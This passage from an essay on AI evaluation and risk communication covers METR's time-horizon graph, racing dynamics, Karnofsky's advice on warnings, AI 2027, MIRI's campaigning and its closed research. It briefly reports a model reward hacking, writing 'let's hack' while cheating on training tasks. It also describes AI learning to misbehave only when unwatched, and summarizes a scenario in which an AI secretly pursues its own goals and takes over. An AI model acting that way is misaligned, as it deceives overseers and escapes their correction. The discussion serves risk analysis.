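- It kept many tasks private, though largely to stop developers from training on them.
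- It discussed risks in several sections of the paper.
- It added caveats and follow-up studies. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), for example, estimates that capping the length of tasks at eight hours would lower the 50 per cent horizons by 10 to 15 per cent.

Readers can easily undo the first two. Every point on the graph is labelled with a model's name, and most people who follow AI know that Anthropic makes Claude. Lee, writing for that audience, pointed out that Opus 4.6 had scored twice as high as the previous leader, GPT-5.2.

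The caveats often get lost. In May 2026 an investment newsletter, Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, said the graph showed how long AI can work before it makes mistakes. METR's page already warns against a misreading close to this one, so more caveats there would not have helped. The newsletter also put the best systems at nearly an hour, more than a year after they had passed that mark, and used the trend to tell investors that software might take over projects that now occupy whole teams for years.

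Private tasks protect the test better, but not completely. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and that only 14 of METR's original tasks were in that range. METR had published the topics of most of its tasks, many of which were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems. A company could train its model on similar exercises, and one or two more successes would noticeably raise the model's score. The post doesn't accuse any company of doing this deliberately, since companies had their own reasons to work on those skills. One of the original paper's authors replied that the small number and narrow range of tasks were among the main reasons people read too much into the graph.

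The METR researcher also considered stronger measures, such as releasing figures less often, making a worse test, or seeking less publicity. The researcher found none of them appealing but thought that might change. A deliberately worse test would mislead officials without hindering companies, which can run their own. Releasing figures less often would delay the warning along with the hype, and would also go against METR's policy of publishing every estimate it can stand behind once a model is public. Seeking less publicity sounds more promising, because METR could brief governments and say little to anyone else, but much of the graph's fame comes from other people sharing it. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople reposting it endlessly, which METR could have prevented only by keeping the graph private.

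### The case that the graph does harm

The person who had built one of METR's tasks and later regretted it argued that the wrong people were using the graph. In January 2026 Pat Grady and Sonya Huang, of the venture capital firm Sequoia, cited METR's trend and wrote that if there was one exponential curve to bet on, it was agents' performance on long tasks. They extrapolated that agents could reliably do a day's expert work by 2028, a year's by 2034 and a century's by 2037. The critic thought the graph had probably brought more money into AI, because venture capitalists tend to follow one another. An article in *The Atlantic* had also used the graph as evidence that AI was not a financial bubble.

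The critic saw this as a struggle between the AI industry, which profits from automating work, and a public that bears the risks. In the critic's view, the graph helps the industry more because using AI already gives ordinary people a fair idea of what it can do. This part of the argument is weak, since people who ask a chatbot for recipes learn little about whether it can do a day's programming, and even less about how fast that ability is growing.

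The argument also draws on Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore ran a chip company, and the industry came to treat his rule as a schedule. Carver Mead, the engineer who named it, said in 1992 that it didn't feel like a physical law to people in the industry, because it depended on what they believed they could do. In 2000 Moore himself called it a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy. Companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't move that fast, so they all invested enough to keep up. METR has compared its own trend to Moore's law. If AI companies come to regard a doubling every few months as the normal pace, they may spend whatever it takes to maintain it, even if none of them trains on METR's tasks.

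One reader answered that the graph couldn't have affected any model up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because it was published after all of them. The reader also argued that AI improves predictably with more computing power and data, whatever anyone wants, so its progress is more like physics than like Moore's law. The reader is right about the dates, but the argument about progress ignores that people decide how much computing power to buy. Rein sees the trend as closer to an economic model, in which competing firms keep putting more resources into better AI.

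The timing is a better defence of METR. Rein told Filan that a colleague drew the first version of the graph in December 2024, using only models from that year, and that it already showed a doubling every four months. The faster pace therefore began before investors or rival companies had seen the graph, so the graph is unlikely to have caused it, though it could still help sustain it by giving companies a target. Moore's law is supposed to have had this effect, leading companies to keep paying for progress as it became more expensive.

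The critic proposed measuring things that developers ought to improve instead. A test of monitorability, for instance, measures how easily people can follow what a model is doing and catch it misbehaving. If companies compete for high scores on such a test, they make their models safer. But a government can't use it to learn when AI will be able to do most AI research.

### Checking the replies against 2026

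The METR researcher's main reply was that companies already believed in recursive self-improvement and were aiming for it, while the public could learn from the graph that it might be feasible within a few years. Someone who wrote as an employee of an AI company agreed that the company cared about long tasks and AI research, but said that METR's test had nothing to do with it.

This reply is more convincing about developers than about investors. A developer has little to learn from METR because it can test its own models every day. Investors can't do that, and may trust a non-profit's figures more than those of a company that is asking them for money.

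The METR researcher also suggested how to check whether the graph's main effect was to drive investment in self-improving AI. If it was, companies would be asking METR how to make their models better agents, businesses would be choosing AI suppliers by time horizon, and companies' leaked or public plans would include targets such as 16 hours by the second quarter of the year. The researcher saw none of this, and thought that companies would find it harder to plan around a time horizon than around Moore's law, because a chipmaker and its suppliers could agree on the size of the next transistor and prepare for it, but an engineer couldn't work out what to build from a target of 16 hours.

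Evidence from later in 2026 mostly supports the researcher's view. After METR released its result for Mythos Preview in May, Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported great excitement among technology enthusiasts, but argued that a new record wouldn't by itself persuade American companies to let AI work unsupervised. If businesses were choosing suppliers by time horizon, a record should have mattered more to them. That summer, Anthropic did invite METR in, but to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

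The sign about company plans is less clear. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave its agents' success rates on real research tasks, grouped by how many hours the tasks would take a person. Between March and October the rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight. So a leading company now reports its progress in much the same unit as METR. OpenAI set no target, though a manager could easily turn the figures into one. The company presented them as a step towards making every AI company disclose signs of recursive self-improvement, and said that publishing them didn't mean it intended to fully pursue such self-improvement.

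These signs are also a lenient test. They would show whether investment was the graph's main effect, but the graph could attract a lot of investment without any company asking METR for advice. The researcher's list omits Sequoia's article, the most direct evidence that investors use the graph. *How to game the METR plot* suggests, based on many anecdotes, that the graph has influenced large investment decisions, but says this is not based on first-hand knowledge of boardroom discussions. Witkin cites a Google DeepMind engineer who called the graph many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal. Lee thinks it has done a lot to create an impression that AI is speeding up. Some of the people the graph influenced probably had money to invest. Nobody has shown how much they invested because of the graph, or whether they would have invested anyway after watching an agent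 write software.

Investors may also have drawn the wrong conclusion. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on METR's trend with what OpenAI and Google had reported about their own work, and found that in practice AI could handle only much shorter tasks. By OpenAI's figures, its agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October, whereas METR's estimates had reached the 16-hour limit of its test in May. If the graph makes AI look more useful than it is, it could attract money too early and frighten officials more than it should. METR warns of this in its caveats about tidy tasks, which is a reason to keep writing them even if the people who write investment newsletters ignore them.

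### Publishing the conclusion without the evidence

METR's most influential report of 2026 again raised the question of what to omit, but this time a company decided. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI.

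Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company did this because the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their own research.

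That may well be true, but as with Anthropic's unpublished papers, outsiders can't tell caution from commercial interest. Readers could take ARC Evals' caution at face value in 2023 because it had no product to protect, but Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR was at work.

The cuts also dealt with only one kind of hazard, by keeping techniques from rival engineers. They left in the conclusion that AI was already doubling the pace of a leading company, which is the part that might make an investor or a government hurry. METR also reported, without much confidence, that it had seen no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had removed the analysis of possible obstacles. Rivals could therefore learn that METR had seen no major obstacle, without sceptics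 being able to check that finding.

The report still had a large effect. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* describes many people shortening their timelines in response, including the AI Futures Project, which had used METR's earlier trend in its scenario *AI 2027*. Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board, gave three days of talks and called for a pause until alignment and security were in a much better state. So measurements can make people more cautious, including people with some power over a leading company. But these people were already worried about AI, and Mowshowitz thought they should have reached the same view months earlier from what the companies had been saying. One sceptic complained that the report was missing too much, and Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence.

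### When revealing capabilities makes a race more dangerous

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager used game theory to study whether competitors take more risks when they know how capable their rivals are. In their model, competitors are developing a technology that gives the winner a large advantage. Each can move faster by neglecting safety, which makes a disaster more likely. The researchers compared what happens when nobody knows anyone's capability, when each competitor knows only its own, and when everyone knows everyone's.

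Openness about what AI systems can do could help or harm. If a company can see that it is ahead, it won't rush in the mistaken belief that it is behind. But two companies that can see they are level may both cut corners to gain a small lead.

An earlier model, which Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016, assumed that the most capable competitor always wins and that only the winner's carelessness can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues considered both assumptions unrealistic. Research involves luck. For example, Enrico Fermi was the first to use graphite to slow neutrons. Soviet scientists had also discovered that graphite would work, but failed to apply it in their nuclear programme.

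They therefore added a number, *d*, for how decisive the race is. When *d* is zero, every competitor has the same chance of winning whatever it does. As *d* rises, the more capable competitor becomes more likely to win. A simple formula with this property gives a competitor of capability *x* a chance of *x*ᵈ / (*x*ᵈ + *y*ᵈ) against a rival of capability *y*.

Suppose two companies are equally capable, and one could become 10 per cent more capable by skipping its safety tests. It gains 100 points if it wins and loses 100 if there is a disaster. Skipping the tests makes a disaster 10 percentage points more likely, so it loses 10 points on average. If *d* is 1, the company's chance of winning rises only from 50 to 52.4 per cent, a gain of 2.4 points, and it should keep the tests. If *d* is 10, its chance rises to 72 per cent, a gain of 22 points, and it will be tempted to skip them. Its rival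 will be tempted too, and if both skip the tests, they are level again but face a greater risk of disaster.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that when luck matters most in a race, no competitor takes the risk, whatever they know about each other's capabilities. When luck matters somewhat less, the danger is greatest if each competitor knows only its own capability, so revealing capabilities is safer. Public knowledge of capabilities becomes the most dangerous case only when luck matters very little.

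The researchers also considered a version of their model in which the losers' carelessness adds to the risk. Weaker competitors then become more careful, since their choices matter even if they lose. But everyone also has less reason to put effort into safety, because they share the benefit with the others, as countries do when they cut carbon emissions. The second effect is stronger, so the total risk rises. The researchers warned readers not to rely too heavily on any one model, including theirs.

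If luck still plays a large part in AI research, their result supports evaluators who publish. But it covers only part of the dispute over METR's graph. The graph mostly shows models that are already public, which rivals can test for themselves, so they learn little about each other from it. Reports on unreleased models, such as those from OpenAI and METR in November 2026, reveal more. Their model also covers only how carefully a given set of competitors will behave. It leaves out investors who might read a report and fund a new competitor, and whether the technology will arrive sooner. A publication could therefore make the existing companies more careful and still speed up AI.

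Nobody has measured how much a company's advantages determine whether it wins the race to build powerful AI. Luck matters while progress depends on new ideas, because a smaller company may have the next one. If AI does most of the research, the company with the best models and the most computers may win much more reliably. Publishing how close the rivals are would then be most dangerous when governments most needed to know what AI could do.

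## Wording warnings and forecasts

A group that writes a warning or a forecast can choose what to put first, what to explain and what to ask for, whereas METR can't choose what its measurements show. Karnofsky wrote an essay about these choices, which includes his story about the friend who hears that AI is powerful and rushes to build it. He tried to work out which ideas are risky to spread by themselves and which make a listener more careful, and he didn't conclude that worried people should keep quiet.

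### Karnofsky's advice

Karnofsky had mixed feelings about spreading only the message that AI is extremely important and may arrive soon, because nothing in it suggests that being first might be bad. He thought the message was incomplete, but not false or wrong to mention, since he had made much the same argument in a long series of essays.

He was also wary of warnings that AI is dangerous without an explanation of how, because these too imply that AI is powerful. People can also lose a vague fear easily. Someone who worries about AI because a chatbot insulted a customer may decide, once the insults stop, that engineers have solved the problem and can develop AI at full speed.

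The messages he preferred explain why winning a race might not help, and what to do instead:

- *Misaligned AI threatens its own builders.* An AI system with goals of its own could defeat everyone, including the country that built it. Karnofsky wanted people to explain how an AI system could come to have such goals, since otherwise the idea sounds like a film plot.
- *Signs of safety can mislead.* The cyclist Lance Armstrong looked unusually clean while he was doping. Training that punishes bad behaviour might likewise teach an AI system to misbehave only when nobody can catch it or stop it. Alarming incidents would then become rarer, and people would relax too soon.
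- *Developers should show safety first.* The people who want to release a powerful system should have to demonstrate that it is safe, so that critics don't have to prove that it is dangerous.

When Karnofsky wrote this in early 2023, he conceded that the AI systems of the day didn't really deceive people in this way. Two years later, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) cited OpenAI researchers who had caught a model cheating on its training tasks, partly because it had written "let's hack" in its reasoning. Writers warning about misleading signs of safety can now use examples like this instead of relying on analogies with cyclists.

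Karnofsky recommended repeated conversations with people who already know the speaker over posts that go viral. He wanted listeners to understand the problem well enough to defend a reasonable position in a detailed argument, which is a lot to ask. One reader complained that Karnofsky's own essay depended on five or ten others, and thought he should state the ideas simply if they were simple. Most people will see any warning about AI as a headline, so it helps to check how much of this advice works in a headline.

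### Rewriting a headline

A charity might announce a new forecast under the headline "Superhuman AI could decide who rules the world by 2030, experts warn". A minister who reads only the headline may want that power. Following Karnofsky's advice, the charity could instead write "Whoever builds superhuman AI first could lose control of it, researchers warn", and add two sentences underneath: "An AI system might pass every safety test and still be dangerous. The researchers think superhuman AI could exist by 2030, and want developers to show that it is safe before using it."

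Each change has a purpose:

- Dropping "who rules the world" removes the prize.
- "Whoever builds" places the danger on the winner. An official in Washington can't escape it by beating Beijing, and an official in Beijing can't escape it by beating Washington.
- "Lose control" names a particular failure. The minister can ask engineers how they would prevent it, which is harder to do with a general menace.
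- The sentence about tests prepares readers for the day when a company announces that its model has passed them all.
- The demand on developers gives the minister something to do other than fund a laboratory.
- The date moves down but stays in. Officials need to know how long they may have, and leaving it out would give a false impression of what the researchers believe.

An investor can still learn from the new version that superhuman AI may be near, and a confident minister may reply that his own engineers are more careful than other people's. Charities also don't control newspaper headlines. When the columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, The New York Times used the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Douthat (2025) asked whether humanity's own creation might destroy it,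 but anyone who read only the headline learned just that AI would be very powerful very soon.

### *AI 2027* and its most powerful reader

*AI 2027* is a good test of Karnofsky's advice, because it contains the messages he recommended and many people read it. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit, published it in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI does more and more of the work of improving AI. China steals one of its models and follows close behind. OpenBrain's researchers then find signs that their newest system is working against them, and a committee of managers and officials has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending, the committee votes to keep racing, and the AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company uses its lead of a few months to design a safer AI, and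 people stay in control.

Eli Lifland, another author, explained why they wrote a story in episode 50 of Filan's podcast AXRP (2026). He said that many people had claimed AI might take over but hardly anyone had worked out how, and that a story feels more real to a wide audience than an abstract argument. They wrote two endings partly because they feared that a single one would make them look more certain than they were.

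A forecast can help to bring about what it predicts. *AI 2027* says in its introduction that the scenario is not a recommendation and that its goal is accuracy. A footnote adds that its writers are emphatically not trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and hope the events do not happen. When the journalist Jasmine Sun interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the writers, for *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, she raised two ways the story might come true. The first was that AI models might learn from it, during training, that taking over is what AI does. Kokotajlo thought that a company whose AI was safe only if it had never read such a story had already failed. He was more concerned about the second, that people might act on the story. His worry, which kept him awake at night "a bit", was that AI companies would put *AI 2027* in their pitches to investors and cite the Chinese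 threat in it to justify cutting corners on safety.

He replied that the companies would find some other justification if *AI 2027* didn't exist. That is plausible for the companies' leaders, since before he published, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. It is less plausible for officials and investors who were hearing the argument for the first time. He also argued that the public has to know where it is heading. He said he would feel silly telling passengers that their bus was going off a cliff but that they mustn't mention it in case the driver sped up. This comparison leaves out competition, since a driver who thinks he is in a race may worry more about being overtaken than about the cliff.

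Vice President JD Vance responded in roughly that way. He told Douthat he had read the paper. When Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know. He asked whether Americans might end up enslaved to AI that China controlled if America paused and China didn't.

But in *AI 2027* China doesn't control its AI. The Chinese system secretly has its own goals in both endings, and the American system does too in the ending where America keeps racing. Vance's question depends on the assumption that whoever wins the race will be able to use the result. Karnofsky's first message and much of *AI 2027* are meant to counter that assumption.

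Readers on LessWrong drew opposite conclusions from the exchange. One thought that if the authors wanted people in the White House to take a pause seriously, they had failed completely. Another called it immensely positive that a vice president would treat a pause as conceivable at all, after a decade in which Washington had approached every new technology as a contest with China. But Douthat brought up the pause, so Vance deserves credit only for not dismissing it.

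Vance would probably have worried about China without reading *AI 2027*, and his other remarks don't suggest that it changed his priorities much. According to The Blaze's *'Full pedal to the metal'*, he told the radio host Glenn Beck that the race to keep America ahead would be critical in the coming years. He was more hesitant in September 2026, according to Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026), but he was uneasy about people treating AI as a person and about some of its uses, rather than about losing control of it.

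### Does *AI 2027* feed a race?

The LessWrong critic thought the story itself encouraged Vance's reading. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, had rewritten the text to make it more engaging, and the critic felt the resulting thriller about spies and stolen models distracted from the argument about safety. Only the American AI ever turns out to be safe, so a reader can conclude that making AI safe and making sure America wins are the same project. The critic also noticed that many of the scenario's shakier assumptions would be worth at least $100 billion to OpenAI if true, which makes the scenario useful to anyone raising money.

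A defender replied that the outcome in the story depends on whether AI is aligned, whoever builds it. If China had slowed down and America hadn't, the American system would have been the one that destroyed everybody. The defender is right, but the story doesn't include that version, so readers have to imagine it.

Lifland said that the group spent some time on a more hopeful ending, in which the world slowed down for much longer than a few months, but couldn't find a version that seemed realistic because it required too much cooperation between governments. Honest forecasters can't include cooperation they don't expect, so an accurate forecast may make a poor argument for caution, since it shows readers a world in which nobody else is being cautious. The group's role-playing exercise has the same difficulty. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, players have included congressional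 staff and researchers from the leading AI companies, and the game starts after China has stolen the best American model. Most games end with somebody building superintelligence.

Saffron Huang, who works on AI's effects on society, objected more generally to forecasts of this kind. In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, she argued that the authors' credentials and smooth narrative made the future look inevitable, while their hope that it wouldn't happen was buried in a footnote. She compared the effect to venture capital, where excitement about a product brings in the money that makes it succeed. A friend of hers who worked in AI safety found the scenario so depressing that it was discouraging. Huang wanted the authors to mark the points where somebody could have changed the outcome, and asked why they hadn't waited until they could publish recommendations alongside the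 forecast. Kokotajlo told her that the recommendations would make more sense once people understood where things were going by default. This resembles the order in Karnofsky's story, except that *AI 2027* explained the danger along with the power and left only the advice for later.

Lifland said that the title of AI 2027 also made more people focus on the date than the authors had expected. When they began writing, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was roughly 2027, meaning he thought AGI was as likely to come before that date as after it. His median had moved to 2028 by the time they published, but changing the dates of the events would have meant a lot of rewriting. In November 2025 the authors added a note saying that 2027 had been the year they thought most likely and that their medians were somewhat later.

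A forecast's most likely year for AGI can be far from its median, the year by which the chance of arrival passes 50 per cent. If a forecaster gives AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028 and 10 per cent in each of the next two years, and spreads the rest over later decades, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is 2030. The forecaster also thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that AGI won't arrive in 2027. A group that fears a race should avoid putting only the most likely year in a title, because that makes AGI sound nearer than the forecaster believes.

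A precise date can also discredit the warning when it passes. In 2023 one member of the AI risk community feared that if nothing terrible had happened by 2028, the 2023 alarm would look silly, and leaders would be harder to persuade just as the real danger began. The suggested remedy was to say that nobody knows when dangerous AI will come and that preparations will take a long time anyway. Others doubted that anyone would feel misled, since AI would be visibly more impressive each year. The reply was that impressive products that do people good might themselves make the warnings look foolish. Kokotajlo told Sun that 2027 would be "a mess" because people would criticise his group for whatever it had got wrong, though most of those critics had never written down a forecast of their own.

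### Two recommendations from similar forecasts

In the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, the company can slow down only because it is a few months ahead. A reader might reasonably conclude that a longer lead would be safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, had openly argued this in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He too thought that AGI was plausible by 2027, that AI would then improve itself rapidly, and that alignment was an unsolved problem. But he thought that researchers could probably solve it, and that the gravest danger was an authoritarian government getting superintelligence first. He wanted America and its allies to protect their secrets, build the computers at home and keep a long enough lead to be cautious at the critical moment.

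Aschenbrenner understood the second half of the warning but disagreed about how hard alignment is and whether China would ever agree to stop, so no rewording would have made him support a pause. He also founded an investment fund based on his view of where AI was going, which shows how easily a forecast of powerful AI becomes financial advice.

Whether a lead gives a country more time to make AI safe depends on how the country gets it. Suppose America and China would both build superintelligence in 2032. If America speeds up enough to be able to finish in 2030, it can wait two years and use them to make its system safe. Superintelligence still arrives in 2032, but Americans decide how to use the last two years and have better AI to help them. But if China responds by speeding up enough to finish in 2031, America can wait only until then, and alignment researchers have lost a year. Keeping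 secrets from China avoids this loss because it lengthens America's lead by slowing China down.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published its own recommendation that everyone slow down together. Axios' *First look* reports that the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 through a deal between the major powers, including a slowdown that America and China could each verify. Several companies in several countries would develop AI gradually instead of racing in secret. The proposal now presents its year, 2040, as a date to wait for, which suits a call to slow down much better than 2027 did.

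One part of the plan conflicts with the habit of withholding technical results. Kokotajlo wants AI companies to be open about everything except their models' weights (the numbers that training produces) so that outsiders can check their work, but rivals could then copy their methods. This matters less if a treaty limits how fast anyone can develop AI, but a company that became this open before a treaty might help its competitors catch up. The authors know that Congress is deadlocked and that relations with China are tense. Kokotajlo said it was still right to recommend what would be good, even to people who probably wouldn't listen.

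### MIRI's turn to blunt campaigning

MIRI thinks that no realistic lead would be long enough. It switched from closed research to public campaigning in 2023, a change that began when it lost faith in the research. Soares had written in 2020 that the research programme MIRI started in 2017 had largely failed, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they had expected. The public also turned out to be easier to talk to than MIRI had feared. Yudkowsky's article calling for a halt was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week, and Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened a Senate forum by asking the guests how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday. MIRI still thought a treaty was unlikely, but it thought every other plan was less likely to work.

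The sole aim of MIRI's 2024 communications strategy is to convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI everywhere. Until they are ready to do that, MIRI asks them to build an "off switch", meaning the laws and computer monitoring that would let them stop later. Its main audience is policymakers and their advisers, and it particularly hopes to reach people with national security experience. Karnofsky worried most about these readers, but MIRI is counting on their practice at thinking carefully about risk.

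Well-meaning people advised MIRI to be more diplomatic, and it gave three reasons for refusing. First, other organisations were already making the moderate case, often while agreeing with MIRI in private. Second, audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them. Third, only the full argument could justify a request as large as a worldwide shutdown, since legislators who half believed the argument would bargain the request down to something useless. MIRI accepted that some people would stop inviting it to meetings.

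MIRI (2024) announced a forthcoming book in its end-of-year update, and Yudkowsky and Soares published it in September 2025 as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title conveys much the same message as the rewritten headline in half as many words. "Anyone" includes the reader's own country, which implies that no country would gain by building it first. The title also gives no date that people could dispute or that could pass without the disaster happening.

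The title also expresses far more certainty than most people who worry about AI have. Lifland, for instance, puts the chance that a misaligned superintelligence would kill all humans at less than half, because keeping them alive would take so few of its resources. A reader who discovers that experts disagree may reject the whole argument, including the part the experts accept. MIRI planned to put the complications in a detailed online reference, but someone who has only seen the title on a poster won't look there. Lisa Thiergart, who then worked at MIRI, disagreed with the strategy from the start. She thought MIRI could contribute more through technical evidence written for regulators, government scientists and decision-makers at AI companies than through philosophical arguments for the public.

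MIRI also chose not to build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, though it supported others who did. It said that this work didn't suit its strengths and that the abilities it feared most couldn't be shown until it was too late. A demonstration can easily become an advertisement, and companies give them all the time. Soares has praised DeepMind for creating less excitement about its work. DeepMind deserves the praise if it really did hold back, because product launches reach far more investors than any charity can, and they spread the message that Karnofsky thought riskiest on its own, that AI is powerful and has arrived.

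### The honesty objection

Choosing words for their effect can turn into concealing what one thinks. In 2023 Leahy, who then ran Conjecture, and Gabe, both campaigners for a halt to AI development, accused much of the AI safety community of doing this. They said that many people believed development should stop but thought a stop was impossible, and publicly supported milder measures to keep their influence, such as companies' promises to add safeguards as their models improved. Although these people avoided outright falsehoods, Leahy and Gabe called this lying because it predictably misled the public about what experts wanted.

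They also thought it was bad strategy. People often told them that most of the AI safety community didn't want to stop all progress, and the head of Anthropic had described a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. If everyone who privately wanted a stop had said so, the position would not have looked extreme. Each person who kept quiet made it harder for the next one to speak. Speakers who choose their wording tactically are unlikely to notice this harm, because it falls on other people.

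Some of the replies disputed the word "lying". One reader pointed out that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 if that is all the legislature will pass, as long as they don't deny wanting $20. Another reader, who worked in animal advocacy, thought that no social movement had succeeded by refusing every compromise. A third asked whether most people at the organisations believed that all progress should stop. If they didn't, Leahy and Gabe were mistaking disagreement for lying.

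One commenter who partly agreed with them gave an example from the Senate. In May 2023, a senator reminded Sam Altman that he had once called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and Altman answered by talking about jobs. After another witness objected that Altman hadn't given his worst fear, Altman said he most feared causing "significant harm to the world". A senator deciding how cautious to be would have learned less from this testimony than from what Altman had written years earlier.

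The objection doesn't apply to most of Karnofsky's advice, which asks people to explain more. It does apply to a charity that expects superhuman AI by 2030 but tells a minister only that AI raises serious questions, because the minister would plan differently if he knew its forecast. The minimum-wage example suggests a workable rule. A group can choose what to emphasise and which policy to campaign for, as long as it gives its real view when asked and doesn't leave out anything that would change the listener's decision. This rule is the reason to keep the date in the rewritten headline.

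### How audiences react

Polling gives some support to the case for speaking openly. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a survey of Americans. Very few wanted AI to develop faster, and substantial majorities supported campaigns and regulations to slow it down, even after the researchers adjusted for people's tendency to agree with whatever an interviewer says. The paper also cites another poll in which 70 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 11 per cent disagreed.

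*Support for AI Development* (2024) used daily surveys of American adults and found that the rapid progress of 2024 had not yet made them want a pause. People who were very willing to take risks agreed that development should go forward, and even those who weren't at all willing were undecided rather than opposed. This is compatible with public support for a slower pace, because a person can want AI development to continue but more slowly. But a campaigner who asks for a complete halt can't count everyone who wants a slower pace as a supporter.

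Neither survey tested how a warning affects the person who hears it, but one study came closer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026 before and after they heard about the risk of catastrophe from AI. It measured how likely they thought a catastrophe was, how confident they were in that judgement and how much priority they would give to preventing it. But Karnofsky's friend could score higher on all three after a talk and still set out to build AI before somebody worse did. People who choose to attend a science talk also differ from the officials Karnofsky worried about.

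Governments may not respond to a warning in the way the public wants. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* notes that most government action on AI had aimed to accelerate it, despite public concern. A more useful experiment would show officials one of the two headlines at random and ask them to divide a fixed budget between a national AI laboratory, safety research and talks with rival countries. If those who read "Whoever builds superhuman AI first could lose control of it" gave the laboratory less money than those who read the headline about who would rule the world, the result would support Karnofsky's advice. If both groups gave it the same amount, charities could worry less about how they word their warnings and think more about whom they send them to.

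## Counting what caution costs research

A charity loses little by wording its warning carefully, because it still publishes the warning. A research group that withholds its work gives up some of the help, criticism and money that published work attracts. When MIRI began withholding its research in 2018, it wrote down what it expected to lose, so readers can compare its later record with that forecast.

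### What MIRI expected to lose

Nate Soares listed five costs in the announcement:

- *Recruitment.* MIRI would have fewer chances to try working with people and find out which partnerships went well.
- *Help to others.* Researchers elsewhere would not hear MIRI's insights as they arose.
- *Feedback.* Visitors and distant colleagues could not correct work they hadn't seen.
- *Money.* Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support.
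- *The burden of secrecy itself*, both social and practical.

He expected these drawbacks to be substantial. MIRI would work hard to reduce the first, and the second didn't worry him much because hardly anyone outside MIRI was using its theories. He thought MIRI would probably face the other three in full. The same drawbacks had kept it from making its research private years earlier, but by 2018 money was less scarce and MIRI was leaving outreach to others, so he thought it could accept them. On balance, he expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research significantly.

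He also saw that the longer MIRI kept a result private, the less time others would have to build on it, and the more likely someone was to waste effort rediscovering it. One doctoral student working on how to limit an AI system's side effects said it would be frustrating to write a dissertation that duplicated ideas MIRI already had.

### What the closed programme produced

MIRI had enough money at first. According to its *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), it received about $6.4 million that year and felt secure enough to skip its formal winter fundraiser. More than two-thirds of the money came from one funder, Open Philanthropy. A group that keeps secrets may do well with one or two large donors who trust its staff, but it is in trouble if those donors change their minds.

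At the end of 2019 MIRI reported that its research was progressing steadily but that the concrete results were disappointing. A year later Soares judged that the programme had largely failed, because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to make it their main work. He didn't know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, whether the problem was too hard or whether the theory was wrong. They gave up partly because the work was moving too slowly. MIRI had expected secrecy to speed it up, and perhaps it did, but not by enough.

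Years later a MIRI employee, speaking personally, said that the institute's research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The employee was answering a critic who wanted MIRI to list its outputs and budgets before asking the public for money. The critic accepted that some projects might be too dangerous to describe, but thought MIRI could still say how many hours it had spent on them, roughly what kind they were and whether they were still going. The employee replied that MIRI published no such lists because it wanted the freedom to try unusual projects without justifying each one at length, not because it feared speeding up AI. The employee added that donors who preferred to pay for a known product should give MIRI less.

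The critic also asked what MIRI's past projects showed about its ability to carry out new ones. When an open project fails, readers can judge from its papers whether the researchers were unlucky or careless, but donors to a failed closed project have only the researchers' word.

One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that MIRI had described its general mistakes but had rarely explained in detail which approaches it had tried and why they failed. Other researchers therefore couldn't check its conclusions or avoid repeating its errors. A failed approach is usually less dangerous to publish than one that worked. But in 2020 several people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the underlying theory, so they had a reason to hesitate to publish.

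### A year inside a closed project

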